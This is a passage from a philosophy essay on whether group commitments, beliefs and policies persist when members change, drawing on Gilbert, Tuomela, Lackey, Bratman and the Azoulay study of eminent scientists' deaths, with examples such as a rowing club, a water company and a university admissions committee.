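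It is less useful for deciding whether a court's commitments outlast its judges. The shared reasons got their authority from majorities of the justices voting at the time, and judges went on citing those reasons long after many of the justices had left. Even if we can reduce the Court's view to its members' opinions, some of those members are now dead. The paper draws on Ludwig's suggestion that each member of a group intends to support whatever the majority favours. That may explain why the losing justices accepted the result in 1972, but not why a justice appointed decades later goes along with it.

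The study also pools citations from all later courts. Vertical stare decisis obliges lower courts to follow the Supreme Court whoever sits on it, so their citations do not measure how firmly the Supreme Court follows its own precedents. Measuring that would require comparing how the Court itself treated a holding before and after the justices who supported it had left.

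## Joint commitments after the people who made them have left

Judges who follow a precedent they dislike can point to the law of their court. Most clubs have nothing so formal, but their members also complain when someone departs from what "we" decided. Margaret Gilbert traces such complaints to a commitment that people make together. She says more than Pettit or List about what members owe one another, but her account starts from people who have each done something to bind themselves. This makes it especially hard to explain how a commitment could survive a complete change of members.

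### How people bind themselves together

*Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015) begins with one person's decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at the Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake by her own standards, even if she chose the café on a whim. Her decision commits her until she changes her mind, which she can do alone and at any time.

In a joint commitment, two or more people commit themselves as one. In the basic case, each openly expresses readiness to enter the commitment with the others, and it is common knowledge among them that they have all done so (roughly, each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on). When Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's", that is enough to jointly commit them to dancing.

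People can jointly commit to a plan, a rule or a belief, always "as a body". Gilbert means that they must act together as a single person with that plan or belief would. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he tells her he is about to prove an important theorem, even if she doesn't privately think he is brilliant.

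Each party to a joint commitment may demand that the others conform and rebuke anyone who does not, entitlements Gilbert calls *demand-rights*. She does not regard the matching obligations as moral, so even burglars who agree to meet at midnight are obligated to each other to arrive on time. Michael Bratman, whose rival account builds shared intentions out of individual ones, holds that people can share an intention without such obligations.

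Reviewing Gilbert's 2014 essay collection, also called *Joint Commitment*, Miller doubts that expressions of readiness can create a commitment. He argues that if I tell you I am ready to commit myself, you learn about my state of mind, but I have not yet committed myself. Bob and Lily may be making an agreement, but then the agreement seems to be the source of their obligations. Gilbert answers that an agreement is itself a joint commitment, which would explain why the parties to an agreement can hold one another to it, whatever its content.

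### Getting out

One party can't cancel a joint commitment alone, because the parties made it together. Andersen and Andersen, in *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments*, discuss Gilbert's example of Queenie and Rom, who are walking to a neighbouring town to do some shopping. Halfway there, Queenie announces that she is going no further. Rom is likely to think she can't decide that on her own. He would have no such complaint if she had asked whether he minded, or if they had agreed beforehand that she could stop whenever she liked. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, says that people acting together ordinarily need the others' concurrence to leave early, and that her theory explains why.

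Queenie can still break the commitment by sitting down. Gilbert is inclined to think that a breach usually lets the remaining parties cancel the commitment but does not end it by itself. Andersen and Andersen add that a commitment can dissolve without anyone cancelling it. In their example, three friends agree in the morning to make lasagne at Brian's house that night, but a violent storm makes the roads dangerous. Brian then has a moral duty not to rebuke the other two for staying at home. When they stay at home, the commitment ends because Brian has nobody to cook with.

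Death differs from other exits because a dead member can neither ask permission nor give it. If she remained a party, the survivors could never cancel the commitment, since they would need her agreement. So Gilbert's rule about cancelling works only if people stop being parties when they die, and probably also when they leave for good. The remaining members' obligations seem to depend, as with the lasagne, on whether they can still do what they undertook. A string quartet that committed to play on Friday may no longer be obligated to if it loses its cellist, but a club of forty can keep its clubhouse open without any particular member.

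### When the last founder goes

Suppose that five people found a rowing club and jointly commit themselves to lending boats to local schoolchildren every Saturday. In one version of the club's history, one founder leaves each year and a newcomer takes his or her place. In the other, all five leave in the same week, and five strangers take over the boathouse and the minute book. There are at least three possible accounts of what becomes of the commitment:

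- **Replacement:** The commitment was the founders' own and lapses when they go. Later members may make a similar one.
- **Joining:** The founders committed themselves as "members of the club". Anyone who comes to fit that description can join the existing commitment by showing readiness.
- **Authority:** The founders committed themselves to a rule, or to whoever holds a certain office, and this can settle matters for later members.

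On the replacement view, the commitment of five founders ends when the first one leaves, and the remaining four need a new one. A founder who is tired of giving up his Saturdays can't withdraw alone, but he only has to wait for somebody else to move away and then decline to renew. This makes the commitment far less binding than Gilbert intends. If the commitment instead lapses only when the last founder leaves, it is hard to see why his departure should cancel what the newcomers owe one another, since by then they have been lending boats together for years.

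Replacement is a much more natural description when the founders all leave at once, because the strangers have never dealt with them. Strangers who lend boats on Saturdays may have made a similar commitment of their own, or none at all. Miller describes two people in locked hotel rooms who can each get a chocolate bar only if both turn a key within five minutes. Each knows the other is in the same position, though they have never communicated, so both turn their keys. He argues that they act together without owing each other anything. The strangers could likewise keep up the Saturday sessions because each enjoys them and expects the others to come. If one of them stopped coming, the others would have no standing to complain, but until then the schoolchildren would notice no difference from a joint commitment.

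The idea that newcomers join an existing commitment best fits the history in which members are replaced gradually. A newcomer turns up on Saturdays and helps carry the boats, and everyone can see that this means joining the commitment. When the last founder leaves, four other people are already parties to it and can rebuke the fifth for breaking it. They can also all agree to end the commitment without tracing the founders.

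But a newcomer has to know what he is joining. A man who came for the Tuesday evening outings and has never heard of the schoolchildren has not shown that he is ready to lend them boats. The club also needs a shared understanding of who counts as a member and what membership involves. *The Conditions of Collectivity* argues that Gilbert's theory presupposes such "principles of membership", which connect what each individual does to a content they all share. Newcomers depend on these principles, even though a club's founders can make them up as they go along.

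If all the founders leave at once and strangers arrive after they have gone, the strangers have nobody to join in the commitment. The founders may have been ready to share it with any future member, but no party to it is left in the club. The strangers can express readiness only to one another, which creates a new commitment in place of the old one.

The man who came for the Tuesday outings is easier to bind if the club's committee has the authority to commit its members. Gilbert allows for joint commitments that rest on earlier ones. If Jane says to her husband, Tom, "You decide where we go" and he says "Okay!", Tom can then commit them both by deciding alone. Similarly, a club's members can agree that the committee's resolutions will stand until the committee repeals them. If one of those resolutions establishes the Saturday lending, a newcomer who accepts the rule is also committed to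 the lending, even if he hasn't heard of it.

The founders still cannot bind the strangers simply by writing the rule down. A joint commitment in Gilbert's sense binds only the people whose wills created it, so the old rulebook does not bind the strangers until they accept it. But once they openly agree to run the club by its existing rules, they take on every resolution in the minute book, including those that none of them has read. If they made a new commitment from scratch, it would cover only what they had discussed. The authority account therefore needs one of the other accounts to explain how the rule comes to bind each new member, but it does show how new members can take on a long record through a single act of acceptance.

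### What the group owes outsiders

The neighbouring club that was counting on a £5,000 loan was never a party to the rowing club's internal arrangements. Heim (2015), in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, separates what members owe one another from what the group owes to others. Friends who order a pizza together owe the restaurant the full price as a group, and each owes the others a fair share. A friend who underpays wrongs the others, but the waiter should not take sides as long as someone makes up the difference. The friends could not cancel the debt by agreeing among themselves, because only the restaurant can release them. For the same reason, the rowing club could not escape its promise by voting to cancel the loan.

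A change of people affects the two debts differently. If the friends slip out and other diners take the table, the restaurant will pursue the friends, but the neighbouring club will write to whoever now runs the rowing club. Gilbert calls people who share a joint commitment a *plural subject*. In *Social Complexes and Aspects*, Baxter (2018) asks whether a plural subject is identical to the united people or is a group entity in addition to them. If it is just the people, the restaurant is right to pursue the friends, but the neighbours need some other ground for their claim on five strangers. They might have one because the strangers accepted the old rulebook, if its rules say that the club's debts stand.

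### People born into a country

A country is like the club whose founders leave one by one, but with millions of members. Gilbert applied her theory to countries in *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006). According to Lefkowitz's review of the book, she holds that being a member of a political society just is having an obligation to uphold its institutions. The members are jointly committed to obeying either a particular person or whoever meets a certain condition, such as being the king's daughter. A commitment to obey a particular person no longer applies once that person dies, but a commitment to obey whoever meets the condition then applies to the next ruler.

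The members need not know one another. Gilbert requires that they share a conception of the population, such as "Americans" or "people living on the island", that all of them are ready to commit themselves with all the others, and that they have expressed this readiness under that description. All this must be common knowledge in the population. In her account of political societies, people who join in this way become parties to a rule that has the authority to settle matters for them. If the rule is a constitution that keeps old laws in force, the commitment can extend to laws that no living citizen voted for.

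One objection is that people born in a country never showed any such readiness, since nobody asked them and most could not easily have gone elsewhere. Gilbert replies that people can express readiness without deciding to, through their actions over time, if the background makes clear what those actions mean. For example, they might vote, or speak of what "we" did in a war. She also holds that coercion does not stop a joint commitment from binding, so people can be bound even if they had no alternative.

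This loosens the condition a good deal but does not remove it. A citizen must still be aware that acting this way will leave him owing something to the others. A man who pays his taxes only because he fears prison, and says so to everyone he meets, has expressed fear rather than readiness to join the commitment. Since the conditions apply to everyone in the population, a few people like him would defeat the commitment unless the population was described in a way that excluded them. The description would have to exclude small children anyway. Gilbert accepts that whether a given population meets the conditions is an empirical question. Her theory explains how citizens could inherit a commitment from the dead, but it can't establish without evidence that the citizens of any actual state have done so.

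Lefkowitz objects to Gilbert's account of coercion. In one of her cases, Jack surprises Carol while she is robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert thinks Jack then has an obligation, though not a moral one, because Carol is in a position to rebuke him if he calls them. Lefkowitz agrees that her rebuke would make sense, whereas it would be bizarre from a burglar to whom Jack had promised nothing. But he denies that the promise gives Jack any reason not to call. If Lefkowitz is right, people who had no choice about joining a political society may be open to their neighbours' complaints when they break its rules, even though this gives them no reason to follow those rules.

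Miller questions whether a single notion of commitment can cover both a shared walk to the shops and a state. He argues that breaking a law is a different kind of failure from abandoning a joint plan, since pickpockets can carry out their plan perfectly and still break the law. The difference matters for newcomers because a state applies its laws to people from birth, or from the moment they cross the border, without waiting for them to show they are ready to commit. The law therefore seems to carry over to new members by some means that Gilbert's theory does not describe.

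### Why scientific communities resist new beliefs

Scientists also join communities that already have settled views. Weatherall and Gilbert (2015), in *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, suggest that some of these communities are jointly committed to their beliefs. Members would then have obligations to one another that discourage them from producing new ideas or weighing them fairly. They think this may help explain what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the long periods in which scientists work within an accepted framework. They also apply this idea to string theorists, physicists working on a proposed fundamental theory, whose habits the physicist Lee Smolin had criticized. On Gilbert's view, outsiders often bring about change because they are party to few or none of a community's commitments.

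In *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, Line Edslev Andersen (2017) offers a simpler explanation of the outsiders' advantage: scientists' training teaches them to see problems in a certain way, and people trained differently see them differently. She also doubts that whole communities often make joint commitments. By the time a belief is important enough to concern everyone in a field, the experts have usually tested it and most of the others believe it on the experts' authority. It is unclear why people who already agree would also make a joint commitment.

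Andersen's best candidate for an exception is the consensus conference. In 1994 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel of 14 people on the diagnosis and treatment of ulcers. The panel heard 22 researchers with different points of view, took comments from the audience and issued a statement. Andersen finds it plausible that the wider community tacitly let this stand as its view. But the statement described itself as a "snapshot in time", which does little to discourage revision. She adds that if communities do have joint commitments, they are presumably also committed to sharing contrary evidence. A scientist who finds such evidence will then breach a commitment whether or not she shares it, so it is not clear that joint commitments slow science down on balance.

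### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research.

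Azoulay and colleagues built a subfield around each paper that listed an eminent scientist as last author, usually the head of the laboratory, in the five years before the scientist's death. An algorithm found other articles with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords, regardless of who had cited or worked with whom. This produced 3,076 subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched these papers to the originals by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age. They compared how the yearly number of articles in the two sets of subfields changed after the death, leaving out the eminent scientists' own papers.

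| Articles in the subfield | Change after the death, relative to the comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By people who had written papers with the dead scientist | 20.7% fewer |
| By everyone else | 8.6% more |
| By everyone else, counting only the most cited 1% of articles | about 38% more |
| All articles | 5.2% more (imprecise estimate) |

The growth came mainly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on literature from outside it, and their work did not generally overturn what the subfield already accepted.

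Few of the dead scientists could have kept newcomers out directly. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and consistent with this, the growth was larger where the dead scientist had been cited more often. Surviving collaborators may also have kept some outsiders away. In the subfields of the more eminent scientists, growth tended to be weaker where collaborators sat on funding panels or received more of the funding, though not all the differences were statistically significant.

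The study fits Gilbert's view that outsiders bring in new ideas, but it does not fit her explanation very well. People who are not party to a commitment have no obligation to respect it, so a joint commitment among insiders can't directly explain why the outsiders held back until someone died. One death also would not release the insiders from a commitment they shared with many others. The results suggest that some of what looks like a community's loyalty to its beliefs is deference to a particular person, which weakens when that person is gone.

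They are also poor evidence about how group agents persist, because a subfield of this kind is probably not a group agent. An algorithm drew the subfield's boundaries from the wording of articles, and a biologist could publish in it without knowing that it existed. It has no members who have shown readiness to do anything together, and it lacks the stable basis for updating its views that Pettit requires of a group agent. A research team or a scientific society might have such a basis, but Azoulay and colleagues did not follow either through a change of members.

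## Beliefs held through offices and authorised members

In most organised groups, a few people settle what the group thinks and everyone else goes along. A bank's directors, not its cashiers, decide whether it expects house prices to fall. The simplest version of Gilbert's account of group belief, as Pettigrew states it, requires all the members to agree openly. Tuomela required this only of the *operative members*, the people whose positions authorise them to settle the group's views. An office usually outlasts the people who hold it, so a belief that belongs to the office might too.

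### Tuomela's positional account

Tuomela published his conditions in 1992, and Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, quotes them in full. A group believes that *p*, in given social and normative circumstances, if and only if it has operative members in certain positions such that:

1. While performing the tasks of their positions and exercising the group's system of authority, the operative members intentionally and jointly accept *p*. Because they have exercised this authority, they ought to continue to accept *p* and to believe it "positionally", meaning in their capacity as holders of those positions.
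2. The operative members mutually believe that condition 1 holds. (Roughly, each believes it and believes that the others do.)
3. Because of condition 1, the other members tend tacitly to accept *p* as members of the group, or at least ought to. This covers only full members who are adequately informed.
4. The group's members mutually believe that condition 3 holds.

Suppose the bank's directors accept that house prices will fall. A loan officer who privately expects prices to rise may say so outside work, but she should assume they will fall when she assesses a mortgage. Tuomela also allows for groups under an outside authority, so a subsidiary can hold a view that its parent company imposed.

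Condition 3 handles turnover among ordinary members well. A loan officer who started yesterday ought to accept the forecast once she hears of it, and the condition does not apply to her until then. Tuomela made no such allowance for the operative members, who have to accept *p* themselves and believe that their colleagues accept it too. But operative members also change. *Group Belief: Summativism in Non-summativist Cases*, a critique of Tuomela's approach, points out that those of the Finnish government do so continuously.

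### When an office changes hands

We can read the account in two ways when this happens. On the *current-holder reading*, a group has a view only while the people now in office accept it. On the *standing reading*, the view lasts from the moment the operative members adopt it until someone with the authority to withdraw it does so.

Tuomela's wording gives some support to each reading. Condition 2 favours the current-holder reading, because people can hardly have a mutual belief about a decision they have never heard of. But the duty in condition 1 arises when the group exercises its authority, and it concerns what people believe as holders of their positions. Such a duty could pass to the next holder, as the duty to lock up a school passes to the next caretaker.

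Suppose the five directors of a water company accept that the lead pipes in the old town are unsafe and resolve that the company will replace them free for any householder who asks. The staff copy the resolution into the operations manual. At the next annual meeting, the shareholders elect five new directors, none of whom has read the manual or has any opinion about the pipes.

| What happens | Current-holder reading | Standing reading |
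|---|---|---|
| The new board takes office | The company no longer has a view on the pipes | The company still thinks they are unsafe |
| The new chair tells a reporter that the company has no view | She is right | She is sincere but wrong |
| A clerk follows the manual and has a householder's pipes replaced | He is acting on a policy that has lapsed | He is carrying out company policy |
| The directors read the manual and openly agree to keep the policy | The company adopts the view again | Nothing changes |
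| The directors read it and vote to cancel the policy instead | They have nothing to cancel | The policy ends with their vote |

The current-holder reading fits the clerk's conduct badly. Unlike the rowing club with the unread minute book, the water company still acts on its old decision. Its staff replace pipes exactly as before, so an observer who assumed the company had dropped its policy would predict its behaviour wrongly.

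Gradual turnover is also a problem. If every director must accept the view, it lapses as soon as one uninformed newcomer joins the board. If a majority is enough, it lapses when the third such newcomer joins, even though the staff and the householders would notice no change that day.

The standing reading has the opposite fault, because it attributes to a group views that nobody remembers. Suppose a company's board accepted in 1931 that asbestos is harmless, and no later board discussed the matter. On this reading the company still believes asbestos is harmless, even if its safety staff always wear masks around it.

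A compromise would be that a group keeps a view as long as nobody with authority has withdrawn it and some members still apply it in their work. The company would then keep its view of the pipes and lose its view of asbestos. This departs from Tuomela, because people with no authority to adopt the view would keep it going.

### Decision structures and assigned roles

The philosopher Peter French had already offered an explanation in 1979 of why the clerk's act can count as the company's. He argued that a corporation has an *internal decision structure*, made up of an organisation chart showing positions and their levels of power, and rules for recognising which decisions are the corporation's own. These rules usually form part of its policy. When people act in their positions and in line with policy, French says, the corporation has acted for its own reasons, whatever its employees privately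 wanted.

French held that such an organisation can survive changes in its membership. He thought its basic policies were less replaceable than its members, and suggested that a radical change of policy creates a new corporation. But a corporation's commitments can survive such a change. Nokia began as a wood pulp mill and later made mobile phones, and a creditor would not have accepted that change as a reason not to repay a loan.

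Schäckermann (2006), in *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency*, defends French and discusses formal and informal decisions under these structures separately. The difference matters when people leave. The clerk can carry out the formal resolution without having met anyone who voted for it. If the old directors had instead agreed about the pipes over lunch and mentioned it to the chief engineer, the policy would depend on her memory and might not survive her retirement.

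Ludwig's view of institutions as systems of roles can explain the same continuity without a group mind. These *status roles*, as he calls them, can include membership of an organisation and the job of spokesperson. When a spokesperson makes an announcement, her act counts as the company's, which Ludwig calls *proxy agency*. People's acceptance attaches to the role, so her replacement can speak for the company on his first morning without everyone having to agree again.

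On this approach, the pipes policy lasts because the present staff accept that past directors' resolutions count until later directors repeal them. The old board passed the resolution last year and the clerk follows it now, so no group mind is needed to explain why the policy lasts. This account doesn't extend to the *belief* that the pipes are unsafe, because none of the directors still holds it and Ludwig cannot assign it to the company apart from its people. At most, he can say that some of the engineers believe it and that the company's rules require the clerk to act as if it were true.

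Dividing work among roles also complicates Pettit's claim that a group's voice can't misread the group's mind, since one office may announce what another has decided. The water company's chair can speak to reporters for the company, but only the full board can change its policy. On the standing reading, she can therefore misreport what the company thinks, and is more likely to if she is new.

### Believing whatever is convenient

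If directors can give a company a belief by voting, they can apparently give it any belief they like, for any reason. Wray concluded that groups accept such views rather than believe them, because they adopt them to serve their goals. Another objection is that belief is involuntary. A person cannot come to believe that it is raining just because someone offers a reward for believing it, but a board can pass a resolution for that kind of reason.

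Jennifer Lackey argues, in a paper for the 94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society, that if a group's beliefs depend on acts its members control voluntarily, then clear cases of a group lying or bullshitting will count as cases of group belief. In one of her cases, a tobacco company's directors know that smoking is harmful and agree to deny it. *Group belief reconceived* (De Ridder 2022) quotes another, in which BP's executives respond to criticism of the chemicals used to clean up an oil spill by jointly accepting that the chemicals are safe and announcing it. Because the executives don't care whether this is true, their announcement is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, but on Tuomela's conditions the company would seem to be stating a sincere belief.

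The objection concerns responsibility as well as the meaning of "belief". *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) explains that, for Lackey, a group can lie or be responsible for lying only if it can believe and assert things. If a company automatically believes its official position, it can never lie by stating that position.

Tuomela imagined a communist party in which nobody personally believes that capitalist countries will soon perish, though all the members accept it in their positions within the party. He said the party does hold this belief, but called it "a spurious group belief". Shokri objects that someone with a spurious belief is only pretending, and so doesn't hold it at all.

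Lackey's own account sets two conditions for a group to believe *p*. A significant percentage of its operative members must believe *p*, and their grounds for believing it must not be seriously incoherent when combined. She calls views that fail these conditions official positions or verdicts.

This makes a group's beliefs depend heavily on who is in office. The water company stops believing that the pipes are unsafe when the new directors arrive, although its official position is still that they are. If a newspaper article about lead poisoning later convinces all the directors, the company believes it again, even if they still haven't heard of the policy and the old board's decision played no part in convincing them.

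### Replies to Lackey

Faria, in *Group Belief* (2021), accepts the main point of the objection. He argues that the supposed examples of groups believing what none of their members believe are only examples of group acceptance. This avoids counting lies as beliefs, and Tuomela's conditions can still serve as an account of group acceptance.

De Ridder tries to keep joint commitment as the basis of group belief by adding a connection to truth. Lackey had rejected such a repair, partly because wishful thinking produces real beliefs that aren't sensitive to truth or evidence. De Ridder answers that a belief only has to strike the believer as true, as the wishful thinker's beliefs do. He looks for an equivalent of this in groups.

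He could require every operative member to believe *p*, but this would give up the idea that a group can believe what its members don't. He instead suggests requiring each operative member to believe the procedure they used is reliable, meaning likely to lead to true results. The tobacco directors chose their position because of the money at stake, and they presumably don't think this is a good way to discover whether smoking is harmful. The condition also helps with involuntariness, because the directors can decide what to announce but can't simply decide to believe their procedure is reliable.

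De Ridder admits that genuine group belief then becomes much rarer than defenders of joint commitment supposed. One standard example is a hiring committee whose members each have a different favourite but agree on Alice, everyone's second choice. Lackey suspects such a committee mostly wants to avoid a quarrel. If its members think so too, they may not regard their compromise as a reliable way to find the best candidate, in which case the committee does not believe that Alice is the best.

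The focus on procedures could help a belief survive a change of board. The water company's new directors would still have to commit jointly to the old board's views, perhaps by adopting the whole manual at their first meeting. But if they think the old board tested water carefully before deciding anything, they could take on its belief about the pipes without examining the evidence themselves. If they thought the old board had merely tried to please the regulator, they could still adopt the policy, but on De Ridder's condition the company would no longer hold the belief stated in the resolution.

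Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, argues that the tobacco company believes what it says, so it isn't lying, and that we blame it for believing badly. On one reading of the case, the company itself has the scientific evidence but doesn't fit its beliefs to it. On the other, only the individual directors have the evidence, because the company has never jointly accepted the studies. The company then lacks evidence it ought to have, like a physicist who protects his favourite theory by avoiding any talk that might refute it.

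Schwengerer still allows that some groups lie. If a board agrees that a drug is addictive and then advertises it as safe, it asserts the opposite of what the group accepts. The tobacco company avoids lying only because its directors took care to adopt the false claim as the official view. That seems wrong, since it lets a company avoid lying by being more thorough about the falsehood. Schwengerer also doesn't discuss bullshit in his reply, so the BP case needs a separate answer.

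His point about evidence is more useful for groups whose members change. He says that a tobacco company's evidence should include the studies partly because its directors know about them, and partly because people expect such companies to know whether their products are safe. The first reason no longer holds if the directors leave and their successors have never seen the studies, but the second applies to any board. Likewise, a householder doesn't need to find out which directors know about the pipes before complaining that the water company ought to know about them.

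### Shokri's account and the current dispute

Shokri thinks both sides are wrong. In his view, Tuomela and Gilbert reduce group belief to a decision about how to act. He compares this with a chess game in which a player promotes a pawn but has no spare white queen, so both players agree to treat a captured black queen as white. They do so for the rest of the game, but neither believes the piece is white. He also thinks Lackey makes group belief too demanding and too rare, since people who have reached a compromise naturally describe it as what "we believe".

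On Shokri's own account, a group believes *p* if and only if a sufficient majority of its members believe "*p*, given considerations based on our group", and are mutually aware that they do. These considerations include the group's identity, rules, discussions, hierarchy and expectations. If ten friends compromise on camping in Banff, each can believe both that Banff is not the best place and that it is the best place given the group. A group can also form a belief without deciding to. In another of Shokri's examples, the friends come to think that jeans are cool simply by spending time together. He describes members more as holders of a group's beliefs than as makers of them. This description fits newcomers, who mostly pick up views the group already held.

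Shokri, however, requires most of the members to hold the belief, not only those in authority. If the water company's employees are members, it can still believe that the pipes are unsafe after all its directors have been replaced, as long as most employees believe this on the company's behalf and know that their colleagues do too. But if most of them work in billing and have never heard of the pipes, the company did not have the belief even under the old directors. Tuomela introduced the idea of operative members to deal with companies like this.

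It is also unclear whether Shokri can exclude the tobacco company. Lackey had argued that a group doesn't really believe something if it reverses its view merely to save time, with no new evidence and no member convinced. Shokri replies that the group may really believe it, because a shortage of time can be a practical reason for belief. If saving time can count, he needs to explain why protecting profits can't, and why the directors don't believe that smoking is harmless "given considerations based on our company". He would presumably say that they are pretending. The camping example doesn't help him much, because the best place can depend on who is going, whereas the effects of smoking don't depend on the company's interests. Shokri leaves the full explanation of "*p*, given *q*" to another paper. Without it, his account does not clearly distinguish a compromise from a convenient lie.

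## Plans, policies and rules of procedure

Few philosophers doubt that a board can decide what its company will do, but many doubt that it can give the company a belief by voting for it. Michael Bratman bases his account of institutions on intentions. He begins with one person's plans, then considers plans that a few people share, and uses these to explain the rules by which a university or a company makes decisions. Unlike shared plans, rules of procedure need not depend on particular people, so a decision made under them can remain in force when the members change.

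### One person's plans

People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others, so they settle some questions in advance. Someone who decides in May to take a law degree has a partial plan, which leaves open where she will study and how she will pay. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) explains that such plans pose problems about means and filter the possible solutions. She now has to find money for the fees, and she can turn down a job abroad without reconsidering her whole future.

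A person's plan is stable if it resists reconsideration, usually out of habit. When a friend praises medicine as a career, for example, someone planning a different career doesn't reopen the question. A plan can be stable at one level and not at another. In an example from *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017), a student keeps his plan to earn a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law.

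Policies are intentions about situations that recur. Some, which Bratman calls self-governing policies, concern what to count as a reason. A man who often wants revenge on his rivals might adopt a policy of giving that desire no weight. He still has the desire, but if he keeps to the policy and has no conflicting one, we can say where he stands on revenge. Bratman can then explain self-government without supposing that a separate inner self controls the man's desires.

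Plans and policies also link the stages of a person's life. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke hold that someone remains the same person through psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Suppose a woman decides in the morning how she will answer a difficult question at an evening interview. She expects to still have that intention in the evening, and she expects her morning decision to help determine her answer. Bratman (2000), in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, counts our sense of ourselves as agents who begin, develop and complete projects among the core features of human agency.

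Someone can break these ties without acting against his values. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, each choice fits something he cares about. Bratman thinks he governs himself at the time of each choice but less fully over the whole period, which leaves open whether he is also irrational.

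### Cooking dinner together

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, uses a couple cooking dinner to explain how Bratman builds a shared intention out of individual ones:

1. Each intends that *they* cook dinner. If he intended only to make a side dish and she only to bake a cake, neither would be under any pressure to see to the main course.
2. Each intends that they do it by way of the other's intention as well as their own. Otherwise he could carry out his intention by seizing her hands and chopping the vegetables with them.
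3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together. If she plans to deglaze the pan with water and he secretly swaps the water for wine, she has helped to cook, but not in the way she planned.
4. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman's later version adds that each person correctly believes that the two intentions depend on each other to persist. The shared intention consists of these connected attitudes, so the couple need neither a joint mind nor a joint commitment of Gilbert's kind. However, *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* (Smith, 2015) questions whether Bratman's theory assumes less than Gilbert's.

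If the wife has to leave and a neighbour takes her place at the stove, the neighbour and the husband need a new shared intention, even if they finish the same recipe. Brown (2025) notes in *Bratman on institutional agency* that institutional intentions, by contrast, survive changes of participants, and can persist when some participants don't support the outcome or even know what it is. Many members of an institution never deal with one another. Shapiro adds that large organisations usually depend on authority, whereas the two cooks are equals.

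### From shared plans to institutions

In his 2022 book *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Bratman bridges this gap with an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For Hart, a social rule is a common habit that people also treat as a standard, criticising themselves and each other for falling short of it. If most people in an office leave at five but nobody minds when someone stays until six, leaving at five is only a habit. They have a rule about washing up their cups if most of them do it and they criticise themselves and each other for failing to.

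Bratman explains this attitude as a shared policy. A worker who leaves a dirty cup is acting against her own policy, so her colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency without showing that the rule is good. Roth (2023), in a review also called *Shared and Institutional Agency*, points out that people can criticise each other this way even in a morally bankrupt institution.

No soldier intends the actions of thousands of strangers, so an army can't share a policy in quite the way an office does. Bratman therefore requires such intentions only of a *kernel* of participants. The others, the *penumbra*, comply because of what the kernel does. They may fear its punishments or find it convenient to do what most people are doing.

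This leaves room for a judge who does her job only for the salary. In Ludwig's theory, members of an institution accept its rules by intending that it work as the rules describe. Bratman, in *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, his review of Ludwig's book, objects that without that intention the judge would not be a member of the state whose laws she applies. He suggests counting her as a member if her reasons for doing her part come, in the right way, from other people who have such intentions, for example because they set up the system that pays her.

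Bratman calls social rules for settling other matters *social rules of procedure*. They create offices and give some of them authority. For example, one rule in a drug company may determine who decides what to produce, and another who decides what to advertise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, there may be no rule above the rest. The rules belong to one institution because they are consistent and interlock, as they do when the company advertises the penicillin it has decided to make.

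When a procedure of this kind yields a decision to do something, the institution intends to do it, provided the decision takes hold. Brown gives Bratman's conditions for a decision to take hold. The decision must be consistent with the institution's other decisions, unless an authorised rule settles the conflict. It must tend to shape what people go on to think and do, and those people must not disagree too much about the relevant facts or the means, unless something compensates for their disagreement. The decision then functions as an intention, because the staff look for ways to carry it out and reject proposals that conflict with it.

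Bratman's example is Medic Supply, a company that decides to send medical supplies to a country. Some members want to relieve suffering, while others are motivated by promises to donors, legal requirements or support for the local government. The company doesn't have to adopt any of these reasons as its own. Its members don't have to share an intention to send the supplies either, because someone who would rather keep them can still accept the procedure that led to the decision.

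This conflicts with Donald Davidson's view that an agent can have an intention only if it also has a large web of other attitudes that make sense of it. Ludwig applies this requirement to every agent and finds that a committee's mind would be almost empty, so he concludes that institutional agents do not exist. List and Pettit also accept the requirement, but think that groups which deal with discursive dilemmas can meet it. Bratman denies that what holds for individual people must hold for every agent. He locates the necessary background of beliefs and aims in the minds of the many people who take part. Hindriks (2023), in *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, reads Bratman's theory as building a genuine whole out of individuals, though one with only a limited range of mental states.

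### An admissions policy and a new committee

Suppose a university's statutes set up an admissions committee of seven. It decides by majority vote, and its policies stand until a later committee changes them. The committee votes by four to three to ask for lower grades from applicants whose schools send few pupils to university. One of the four cares about fairness, one has seen figures suggesting that such students do well, one wants to meet a government target and one hopes for good publicity. The policy they adopt is an institutional counterpart of a self-governing policy, since it sets what the admissions staff should count in an applicant's favour.

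The staff draw up a list of schools, rewrite the offer letters and drop a plan to ask everyone for the same grades. On Bratman's account, the university now intends to make the lower offers, although three of the seven members opposed them and the other four never agreed on a reason.

All seven committee members leave in July, and their successors don't take office until October. For three months there is no committee, but the university still has its policy. The registrar, the senate and the staff still accept the statutes, and the staff keep sending out the offers.

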